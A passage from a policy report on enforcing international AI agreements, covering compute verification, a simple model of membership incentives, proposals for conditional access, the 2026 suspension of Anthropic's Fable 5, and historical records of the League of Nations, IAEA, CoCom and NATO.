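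More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the four checks wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent data centres, about 790 of 20,000 sites would be flagged. The 20,000 figure is in the middle of the estimated range for data centres above 0.1 megawatts. With only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, the body would need some other way to clear most of the flagged sites.

### What inspection gives away

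An inspector who can tell what a data centre is doing may also learn how to copy its work. Companies worry that inspections would expose their code and training methods, and armed forces worry about exposing more than that. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even a site's location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information. A register of data centres, for example, would help a rival's armed forces plan to bomb them.

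The board suggests several ways to check compliance while learning less. Some recent chips support confidential computing, which lets a developer and an evaluator run a test using a program both have read, without the developer revealing its model or the evaluator revealing its questions. Both learn only the result. This already works for some checks, but the board doubts that it would keep out every intelligence service. Tamper-detecting meters would expose even less because they measure only the chips' power use and communication, but they would also make it harder to tell what the chips were computing.

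For the most sensitive work, rivals could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. A laboratory would bring its model there to be checked, and neither side could secretly alter the machines used. This is the most convincing remedy for two governments that trust nobody else's hardware. But they would have to build the centre first, and a laboratory would have to let its most valuable model leave its premises.

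To protect secrets, the MIRI agreement bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site, and it would allow military data centres to have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. Yet the central technical body could demand copies of models from monitored training runs and would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, this rule could send a Japanese company's model to both governments. Other countries would have good reason to object, and the two leading powers might worry about what they would reveal to each other. The body would also hold a collection of models that any intelligence service would want to steal.

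Limiting the inspectors' mandate may protect some secrets. Inspectors don't need access to code to confirm that chips are switched off, but they have to read it to decide whether a training run uses a forbidden algorithm. The broad research ban in the MIRI agreement therefore requires its members to reveal more than a simple ceiling on computation would.

### Which promises governments can check today

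With the owner's consent, inspectors could already confirm that a declared data centre is switched off, or that a company tested a particular model before releasing it. They could therefore check compliance with the testing rules that Amodei and Hassabis want for models that companies declare. Governments can also check with some confidence that there are no very large undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, though they can't rule out that someone could do it.

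A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations is a borderline case for enforcement. A government with 10,000 hidden chips would need about four months to exceed it, which gives the other members time to notice, but a careful government might well conceal a site of that size. Nobody could reliably enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ against such a government today, because it could exceed that limit in about a day at the same site, or in four months with a single container of chips.

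OpenAI's proposed slowdown would be harder to check than either ceiling if it covered research as well as training. A laboratory could obey every limit on large training runs while its staff improved their algorithms on a handful of chips. Outsiders also can't verify the promise Bessent reported from Shenzhen, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, because neither a chip's location nor its power use shows who approved an attack.

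## How membership conditions change what a body can demand

Catching a state that breaks a rule changes little unless the state loses something as a result. An international body has no army, so the most valuable thing it can withdraw is usually membership, along with the access to chips, models and markets that comes with it. How much the body can demand in return for membership depends on who belongs.

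A small group of like-minded governments can agree on stricter rules than a broad body can, but it covers fewer laboratories, and many of the developers its members worry about may be outside it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recommends a small coalition of partners that together control the essential parts of the supply chain. It argues that existing export-control regimes have too many members, need consensus for every decision and update their lists too slowly to keep up with AI.

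Friendly governments don't automatically agree either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty regulate the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen of them define which AI models their rules cover. Fifteen of those use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, while the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. These governments would have to agree on which models to cover before they could make a common rule for frontier models.

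### A model of access and compliance

The following model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a state values access to the body's chips, models and markets at *A*. Breaking a rule would save it *c*, perhaps because its laboratory could skip a long test. If it does break the rule, there is a probability *p* that the other members will catch it and exclude it. Its expected loss is *p* × *A*, so it complies if

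*p* × *A* ≥ *c*

The chance that a cheating state is excluded, *p*, depends largely on the quality of inspection and intelligence and on the members' willingness to expel an offender. Suppose cheating saves a state 10 (*c*) and the state values access at 20 (*A*). At *p* = 0.4 it expects to lose 8 by cheating, so it cheats. At *p* = 0.6 it expects to lose 12, so it complies. A state that values access at only 5 would lose less from exclusion than it saves by cheating, so it would cheat at any *p*, even if better inspectors caught it more often.

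*A* measures how much better access to the body's model is than the state's best alternative. A state that can download a free model nearly as good as the body's has a low *A*, even if the body's model is very good.

By the same formula, a state would keep a rule only if its burden is at most *p* × *A*. The table shows this limit for three imaginary states at *p* = 0.6.

| State | Value of access (*A*) | Costliest rule it would keep |
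|---|---|---|
| Buys its chips and models from other members | 30 | 18 |
| Has some AI industry of its own | 20 | 12 |
| Builds its own frontier AI | 5 | 3 |

A body made up of the first two states could adopt a rule that cost each member up to 12. If the frontier state joined, a rule that every member would follow could cost each of them no more than 3. The body would have to choose between a stricter rule that the frontier state, its most important member, would break and a milder one that all members would follow.

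Real states also differ in *c*, which makes the problem worse. A country with no frontier laboratory gives up almost nothing by accepting a ceiling on training, whereas the United States or China might give up a great deal. The states most tempted to break such a rule also tend to have the least to lose from exclusion, because they can build frontier AI without the body.

A larger membership does have one advantage, which is that each state has more to lose. Suppose each partner's market and supplies are worth 2 to a state that could save 10 by cheating. With eight partners, *A* is 16 and the expected loss at *p* = 0.6 is 9.6, so the state cheats. A ninth partner raises the expected loss to 10.8, so the state complies. A body that can't hold its members to a rule while it is small might be able to after it grows, if the newcomers have something the others want.

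The model leaves out a government's own interest in safety. A government that would test its laboratories' systems anyway gains little or nothing by breaking a testing rule, so it may comply even if exclusion would do it very little harm. The threat of exclusion matters most for rules that governments would rather not follow.

### Who could afford exclusion

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of AI compute at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15 per cent, close to the figures from the UN's scientific panel. It gives the European Union 5 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for everyone else. Threatening to withhold computing power would therefore put pressure mainly on the countries that share the last tenth, and not on the United States and China, which are best placed to train a forbidden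 system.

These percentages describe who has chips now, but even the United States can't replace its chips alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the American industry depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. A body that included all of these suppliers could, in theory, make exclusion harmful even to the United States. Brookings advises the suppliers not to use their position to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. American export rules already cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so each side could seriously damage the other.

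The suppliers' influence might also be temporary. Forethought imagines a bargain in which allies keep providing chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. The allies might worry that Washington would change its mind once it had superintelligence and could dominate without them. In the model, *A* would fall sharply for the United States just as *c* became very large. Forethought suggests giving the allies kill switches so that they could destroy American data centres if they lost access. It presents this as an idea for a much later stage, but it is hard to imagine an American government ever agreeing to it.

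Nobody can threaten China with the loss of advanced chips that export controls already deny it. If China gained access to them by joining an international body, as it could under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, it would have something to lose. But expulsion would stop only future deliveries, and chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working for years unless their makers had built in a way to disable them.

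*Keep the Future Human* (2023) avoids some of these difficulties by making the self-sufficient states the founders. The United States, China and any other country that can manufacture advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency. The agency and the signatories would agree on limits on computation, which each country would write into law. Export controls would keep high-end hardware from states that stayed out, while signatories could get technical help. The threat of exclusion would bring in later members, but the founders would restrain themselves mainly because each wanted the others restrained.

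### Altman's forum

In July 2026 Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and give expert analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make the technology available to nations and companies "that participate and follow the rules". Amodei's coalition is based on a similar exchange.

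For most countries *A* would be large, since they have no frontier models of their own, so the forum could ask quite a lot of them. It could require their companies to check who their customers are, protect credentials, and stop anyone from reselling chips to blacklisted buyers. These rules are useful against outsiders who steal or misuse members' models. But the countries that would follow them most readily train few of the systems that worry Altman.

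He also wants the forum to oversee the laboratories and protect them from commercial pressures that could lead to unsafe racing. Conditional access does little for that purpose, because OpenAI won't lose access to its own models and Washington is unlikely to shut American companies out of a forum it leads. To discipline the laboratories, the members would need a different penalty, such as refusing to buy from a company that broke the rules. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question because outsiders can see little of what happens inside the data centres where companies train frontier models. In the model, that means a low *p* as well as a low *A*.

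Altman's company also sells the technology that the forum would distribute, so it would benefit commercially from a plan that makes American AI the reward for good conduct. The plan could still be a good one, but the other members would want some say in who loses access, and Altman's description, as reported, doesn't specify who would decide.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a system of conditional access in more detail. Its proposed International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose regulation met them. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies. This would make joining easier for states with frontier laboratories, because they would not have to let foreign inspectors near their industrial secrets. Countries with few regulators of their own could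 have the organisation monitor their companies.

Certified countries could put pressure on the rest by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and by ending exports of specialised chips to those countries. The import ban matters for the compute problem because a country that makes its own chips and models can ignore an embargo but may still want to sell its products abroad. *A* then includes its export earnings as well as its supplies.

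These controls would cost the certified countries money too, so each would be tempted to keep trading and let the others do the enforcing. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. After a transition period, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to gain or keep certification. A member that kept buying from uncertified countries would risk losing its certificate. Trager and colleagues say states would then have to act collectively to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them as they normally do.

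The import ban would be much harder to enforce in 2026 than it looked in 2023. Companies now use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, so a car or a medical scanner may have been made with the help of several AI models from different countries. Customs officers can't detect this by examining the product. A ban that covered only the direct sale of AI models and services would be easier to enforce, but an uncertified country would lose less trade.

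Trager and colleagues want governments to try a small body and a broad one at the same time. A core group would negotiate a global system with input from all UN members, while smaller sets of states could start their own version and admit others later. A working small system would also give its members more leverage in the global talks, because they could fall back on it if the talks failed. The standards would cover only civilian AI and would start with dangers to public safety, where governments' interests overlap most. Each country could add to these minimum standards. This keeps *c* low enough for many states to join, but the rules would not cover a secret military project.

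Precedents for an international AI body include the bodies that regulate civil aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which writes rules against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) explains that all three check whether countries have adopted the recommended regulations, and in some cases whether they enforce them. These checks are more intrusive than letting governments report on themselves, but less intrusive than inspecting data centres.

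The task force is the most useful of these examples because it has put pressure on states that never joined it. In 2000 it named 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, none of them members, and it added eight more the following year. Banks elsewhere had reason to treat transactions with these places as risky, which was a serious problem for small financial centres that depended on foreign deposits. All 23 changed their laws and procedures, and by late 2006 the task force had removed them from the list.

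Iran and North Korea have been much less responsive. Both have spent years on the task force's later blacklist, but American sanctions had already cut them off from much of the international banking system, so being listed did them little further harm. The United States has felt less pressure for the opposite reason, since it is difficult to imagine the world's banks shunning the dollar. In 2016 the task force gave it the lowest mark for the transparency of company ownership but did not list it, though one bad mark doesn't normally lead to a listing.

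This fits the model fairly well. The blacklist worked on places that needed foreign banks, and had less effect on states with little access left to lose or that were too important to exclude. For an AI body, the small financial centres correspond to countries that host data centres or resell chips. A certification system could probably make these countries tighten their rules, which would help against smuggling. The precedent gives much less reason to expect that it would influence the United States or China.

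### Using markets to reach the companies

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose putting pressure on the frontier states' AI companies directly instead of going through their governments. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, they argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members should open their combined markets only to companies that test their models before deployment and accept independent audits. These countries would also share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents.

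This changes who has to comply. The American government may be able to do without Brazil, but an American AI company with enormous data centres to pay for wants customers everywhere. *A* becomes the company's expected profit in those markets, and *c* becomes the cost of testing and delay. *p* is close to 1 for one part of the rule, because a company can hardly sell a model to the public in secret. Audits matter because regulators would find it harder to detect poor testing or withheld results.

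Europe has some experience with this method. Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but adds that a region that regulates without capability of its own is only managing its dependence on others.

The countries would have to act together. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* reports that India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude after the United States, with 5.8 per cent of use of the Claude.ai website, so no other country except the United States has a larger share. A company could give up one such market if the testing were expensive enough, but giving up a dozen would hurt it. Common conditions would require common definitions, which the twenty jurisdictions still lack. Until they agreed on them, a company could play the governments against each other.

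The plan also wouldn't reach a model that a laboratory used only internally, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because market access gives governments leverage over products. Governments could cover such models by requiring an audit of the whole company before it sold anything. Like Spielkamp's plan to enforce existing laws, market conditions would do little about military programmes or Chinese laboratories that give their models away.

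Companies could also respond by withholding their best models from these countries. If the models had become essential to their hospitals and banks, the middle powers would lose more from this than the companies, so companies can make threats as well as receive them. Brookings expects that Washington would also react if middle powers tried to build joint capacity, and that it could put conditions on sales of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage them. A rule that directly restricted American companies would presumably provoke at least as strong a reaction.

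LaForge and Orr want a coordinated agenda, with clear red lines, ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks safety advocates should stop asking middle powers to lead on global governance and instead help them pursue their national interests. These aims overlap, because a government that can test foreign models and bargain over access is better protected and could also help enforce common rules. They conflict when a company offers one country a data centre or early access in return for dropping the conditions.

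### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The United States has shown how fast a supplier can cut off access. On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

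By Anthropic's account, the government believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had seen the technique expose only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund. Approved American organisations and partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards the next day. The government lifted the controls 18 days after ordering them, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

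The timing was awkward for America's partners. The EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency earlier that month, and India had just gained access to Mythos to strengthen its defences. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were already studying or trying out, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The immediate economic damage was probably small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) points out that the models had only just come out and that any European company was unlikely to have built its whole business on them.

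The episode shows that a supplier can exclude other countries within hours and without consulting anyone. When a body relies on exclusion, the penalty should fall only on the offender, but here the company could not separate foreigners from Americans and had to shut out both. An AI body would need companies to verify where their customers are and who they work for before it could expel one country and leave the rest connected.

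The order could not make states keep rules, because the allies hadn't broken any. Arbitrary exclusion like this weakens the incentive to comply. If a state in the model obeys every rule but still has a one-in-five chance of losing access for unrelated reasons, good conduct protects only four fifths of *A*. With *A* = 20 and *p* = 0.6, the expected loss from cheating falls from 12 to 9.6, and a state that would have kept a rule costing 10 now breaks it. A body could reduce this effect by publishing the grounds for exclusion and letting the accused state reply before it lost access. Anthropic asked for a similar domestic process for blocking unsafe models, one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

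### What the allies did next

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed again that Europe needs technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers agreed the episode was a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

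Of these remedies, a European model would lower *A*, so a body that offered American technology as its reward could demand less of Europe. A firm contract would keep *A* high and reduce the risk of arbitrary exclusion, so Europe would be more willing to accept conditions. If Washington wants allies to follow rules in return for access, it has good reason to prefer Röttger's solution.

India's history suggests that repeatedly denying countries technology pushes them towards self-reliance. After India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier states formed export-control groups that withheld sensitive technology from it. Deccan Herald argues that each denial eventually pushed India to develop its own capability, and that the Fable 5 order is a reason to do the same with AI. The order treated friends and rivals alike, whereas an earlier American framework, since withdrawn, had sorted countries into tiers.

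Building a frontier alternative to American and Chinese systems would be extremely expensive, but Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized economies could do it together. They describe these economies as choosing between depending on those systems and being weak without them, and propose a partnership to pool computing power, data and research. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But even if all those other countries pooled their compute, they would have only about 10 per cent of the world's total, less than China has. Abecassis and colleagues expect that European and other partners' capacity could produce frontier models within a few years, but acknowledge that staying at the frontier would probably take significantly more investment.

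Brookings thinks middle powers cannot match the leaders in everything, and recommends a narrower effort in robotics and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical services. Members would get access to shared computing power and models in proportion to what they contributed, whether money, technology, data or a promise to buy. They could still work with American or Chinese firms, but could not pass on shared assets or accept deals that endangered the group's security. So the alternatives would have membership conditions too, and could enforce them only if their own technology were worth having.

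Plans have so far outpaced funding. In February 2025 the EU announced a goal of 20 billion euros for very large AI data centres. It opened the tender in July 2026, a few weeks after the Fable 5 episode, with up to 10 billion euros of public funding and at least 20 billion more expected from private investors. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, roughly twenty times the European total. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, is due to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and would therefore remain exposed to American export rules.

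This search for independence also predates the episode. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission had proposed a law to change how public bodies buy cloud and AI services. The order showed that a danger which had been hypothetical could happen. It may also have helped Chinese developers, whose models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. Once a country has downloaded one of these models, no foreign government can switch it off. For a state that mainly wants good software, such a model lowers *A* at almost no cost, long before any European or Japanese one is ready.

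Washington has considered discouraging countries from joining such alternatives. It leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain group with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that signing the group's declaration is incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The letter is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether it would be sent. It seems to be aimed at China's AI cooperation organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project between, say, Japan and Germany.

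A condition like this is meant to keep *A* high by denying members a second source of supply. It could work on a country that needs American chips and has no other way to get them. It could also persuade middle powers that joining an American-led body means giving up the chance to build anything of their own, and some may then decide not to join. Kazakhstan has signed up to both the American group and the Chinese organisation, and would have to decide which to give up if Washington enforced the condition.

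## Whether members punish one another: the record of earlier bodies

The United States probably would not shut out a partner like Kazakhstan, because governments dislike punishing countries they need. This is a problem for a body that polices its members, which will eventually have to punish one. A body that defends against outside threats seems to avoid the problem, because its members share an enemy and so should want to keep their promises without being threatened.

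In *The Illusions of Collective Security*, published in The National Interest after the Cold War, Lagon argues from history that alliances against a named enemy have worked best, alliances against unnamed outsiders less well, and collective security worst of all. The records of four bodies, one for each of Duffield's types, help test Lagon's ranking.

### The League of Nations and Italy

Members of the League of Nations promised to immediately cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. Ethiopia first appealed to the League in December 1934, after a border clash with Italian forces. Italy spent the next ten months shipping troops to East Africa, and invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935.

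The members agreed quickly about who was to blame. Four days after the invasion, every Council member except Italy accepted that Italy had broken the Covenant. Fifty of the 54 states at the Assembly took the same view. A committee then drafted five measures in just over a week, and Ireland later printed the text in the Irish Statute Book. Members would:

- sell Italy no arms
- lend it no money
- buy almost nothing from it
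- stop supplying it with transport animals, rubber and certain metals and ores
- help one another to replace lost trade

About 50 governments accepted each measure, and the four that restricted trade and finance took effect on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion.

The list left out oil, coal and steel. Winston Churchill later mocked it for banning sales of aluminium, which Italy already produced in surplus, according to Together We Learn's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. But the committee had picked goods that came mainly from League members, because Italy could have bought the others elsewhere. The United States, the most important outside supplier of oil, had decided to stay out of the sanctions. *1935 sanctions against Italy* (1997), an Oxford working paper, concludes that an oil embargo by the League alone would have failed, and that Italian industry could have survived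 a coal embargo if Germany had kept supplying it.

Britain and France also held back because they feared starting a war in Europe and hoped for Italy's help against Germany. In December their foreign ministers proposed a peace that would have given Italy part of Ethiopia and exclusive economic rights in much of the rest. Together We Learn's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* says that both ministries wanted a compromise to avoid imposing an oil embargo. The plan leaked, and the British minister resigned.

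League experts reported in February 1936 that an oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to work, even with American help. If members had begun one when the report came out, Italy would have run short in the second half of May, after Ethiopia's emperor had fled on 2 May. An embargo that began with the other sanctions in November 1935 might have worked in time, but only if the United States had joined.

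The League lifted its sanctions in July 1936. By then Mussolini had used them to rally Italians behind the war, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*. The partial sanctions had angered Italy without stopping it. Fear of Germany made Britain and France, both League members, less willing to punish Italy, which they had tried to keep as a friend.

### The IAEA with Iraq, North Korea and Iran

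The IAEA's inspectors look for breaches, its Board judges them, and the UN Security Council decides on any sanctions. Some of these stages have worked much better than others.

In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, which International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors missed even though they regularly checked the country's declared material. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made it accept far more intrusive inspections, and the inspectors found the programme and dismantled it. This was the strongest enforcement in the agency's history, but it happened because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. The inspectors' earlier failure to detect the programme led governments to agree the Additional Protocol in 1997.

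Inspectors did much better in North Korea. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Board reported it again within two months. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon.

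Iran's secret enrichment site became public in 2002, and the IAEA's Board reported the country to the UN Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused. Governments suspended the sanctions under a 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. Iran later exceeded those limits, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025.

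On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities less than a day later, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation. The IAEA lost track of about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. This stock contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity.

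On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any action. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in November the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said he could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful. Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the latest war, which began in February, had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

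The attacks did more physical damage to Iran's programme than sanctions had, but they also left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Iran's foreign minister accused the agency of risking becoming political cover for such attacks. The timing doesn't show that the Board's finding caused the attacks, and Israel must have planned them well in advance. Even so, a government deciding whether to admit AI inspectors to its data centres could reasonably worry that their findings would help a rival justify bombing the centres.

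### CoCom and the propeller machines

CoCom's members agreed not to sell militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. The committee had no founding treaty and made decisions unanimously. Each government enforced those decisions through its own law. By 1987 the committee had 16 members, according to the Reagan Library (1987).

In 1983 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four giant milling machines for shaping ships' propellers. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. Quieter propellers make submarines harder to detect. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* describes how the sellers disguised the machines as a less advanced type, and how Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its equipment was going to a civilian plant. All four machines were running in Leningrad by late 1984.

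A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal told CoCom about it in late 1985. The Japanese government questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and took no further action until the United States pressed Tokyo with more evidence. In May 1987, about two and a half years after the last machine began work, Japan's trade ministry barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. That was the harshest administrative penalty available, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. A Japanese court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives.

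American politicians wanted much heavier penalties. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions, and according to a government paper released by the CIA, working with Japan and Norway to improve their controls would be more effective. In 1988 Congress nevertheless barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from selling to the United States for three years, and excluded both parent companies from most federal contracts for the same period.

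Norwegian police found that British, French, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) concludes that few NATO members seemed to be enforcing their export laws adequately. The members shared a powerful enemy, but each government had firms that wanted the business, and a single sale did little visible harm to the country that allowed it.

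Allies did punish allies in this case, though the punishment came mainly from national governments. Congress could threaten Japan because Japanese companies needed the American market. The threat and the scandal also led Japan to tighten its export law in 1987. The damage from the sale is harder to judge. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had similar French equipment, and American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived.

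### NATO and its single call for help

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Each ally then has to help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force but doesn't have to. An ally that sent only medical supplies could still claim to have kept its promise.

NATO's members have invoked Article 5 once, on 12 September 2001, the day after terrorists attacked New York and Washington. They made the decision conditional on evidence that the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed it on 2 October after American officials briefed them. NATO aircraft then patrolled American skies for surveillance, and its ships patrolled the eastern Mediterranean. The United States began its war in Afghanistan outside NATO's command, with partners it chose. NATO took over the international force there in 2003.

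The response was fast and friendly, but it was a very easy test of the alliance. The allies were helping their strongest member against an enemy with no army that could strike back at them in Europe. Nobody knows whether they would have responded as readily if the Soviet Union had attacked West Germany and helping could have meant nuclear war.

NATO has done little to make members pay their share, although even allies who fear the same enemy are tempted to leave the expense to others. In 2014, when only three of the 28 members spent 2 per cent of national income on defence, they agreed to aim for that level within a decade but set no penalty for missing it. Most members had reached the target by 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and repeated American complaints. Trump has also suggested that the United States might not defend allies who spend too little. This threat to withhold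 the main benefit of membership may have helped raise spending, but it also gives an enemy reason to doubt the promise on which deterrence depends.

The treaty lets a member leave with a year's notice but has no clause for expelling one. Under general treaty law, the other members could end the treaty with a member that had seriously broken it, but only if they all agreed, so one sympathetic member could block it.

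NATO has no procedure for expelling a member, so allies have to penalise one another in other ways. In 2019 Turkey took delivery of Russian air-defence missiles that American officials feared could expose the secrets of the F-35 fighter. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme and later put sanctions on its arms-buying agency. Turkey kept its seat in NATO and used its vote to delay Sweden's entry. The League of Nations could expel members, and in December 1939 it expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. The war continued for another three months, until Finland gave up territory.

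### The records compared

The table gives the League, CoCom and NATO one row each, and divides the IAEA's record by country because the outcomes differed so much.

| Body and rule | Breach or trigger | Time to respond | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **League (collective security):** cut off a member that starts a war | Italy invades Ethiopia, October 1935 | 4 days to a finding, 46 to sanctions | Bans on arms, loans, imports and some materials, but not oil | Italy wins in seven months |
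| **IAEA (arms control):** declare nuclear material and accept checks | Iraq enriches uranium secretly in the 1980s | Undetected until 1991 | Intrusive inspections after the Gulf War | Inspectors dismantle the programme |
| IAEA, same rule | North Korea expels inspectors, December 2002 | 2 months to a report, nearly 4 years to broad sanctions | UN sanctions after its first nuclear test | It keeps its weapons |
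| IAEA, same rule | Iran's secret site exposed, 2002 | Over 4 years to sanctions | Several rounds of UN sanctions | A deal in 2015, which later collapses |
| IAEA, same rule | Board finds Iran in non-compliance, June 2025 | 15 months to a report | Israel and the United States bomb sites; the Council is divided | No access to the bombed sites by November 2026 |
| **CoCom (export control):** sell no listed goods to the Soviet bloc | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sell propeller machines, 1983–84 | About 2½ years after the machines were running | Penalties from Japan and the US Congress | Japan tightens its law; the Soviets keep the machines |
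| **NATO (alliance):** help a member under attack | Terrorist attacks on the United States, September 2001 | 1 day, then 20 more to confirm | Air and sea patrols | Allies help, each as it chooses |

### Whether the outward-facing bodies had easier tasks

The most useful comparison is between bodies with similar rules. The IAEA and CoCom both asked members for ongoing restraint, and members of both cheated. CoCom's members shared an enemy, but 140 illegal sales still took place over ten years, and CoCom had no inspectors to detect them. The IAEA missed Iraq's programme but caught North Korea's false declaration within a year of starting inspections there. For rules of this kind, the record doesn't show that bodies directed at outside threats work better than those that police their members.

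Lagon's ranking looks stronger for the League and NATO, which both promised help after an attack. But the League had to act against a European great power in the middle of a war, with the main oil supplier outside the organisation, while NATO has never had to fight a great power. The League did better against a smaller offender in 1925, when Greek troops entered Bulgaria. The Council told Greece to withdraw, and Greece did so within days and paid compensation. So an offender's strength matters at least as much as its membership.

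Lagon's other evidence is that governments set up the UN, then the Brussels Treaty Organization and then NATO in the late 1940s, each more effective than the last. NATO's founders made agreement easier by leaving out the Soviet Union, which could then not veto their decisions, but they also gave up on managing the relationship with Moscow through NATO. The United States and the Soviet Union still needed arms control agreements to limit their nuclear weapons, and no alliance could provide those.

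Lagon's treatment of the Gulf War also helps his ranking. Iraq was a UN member that had invaded another member, and the Security Council authorised other states to expel it, so many people count the war as a success for collective security. Lagon calls the force essentially an American-led coalition built around NATO members, and uses it as a model for alliances against unnamed enemies. He is right about who did most of the fighting, but the UN's authority made it easier for other countries to take part, so neither kind of body deserves all the credit.

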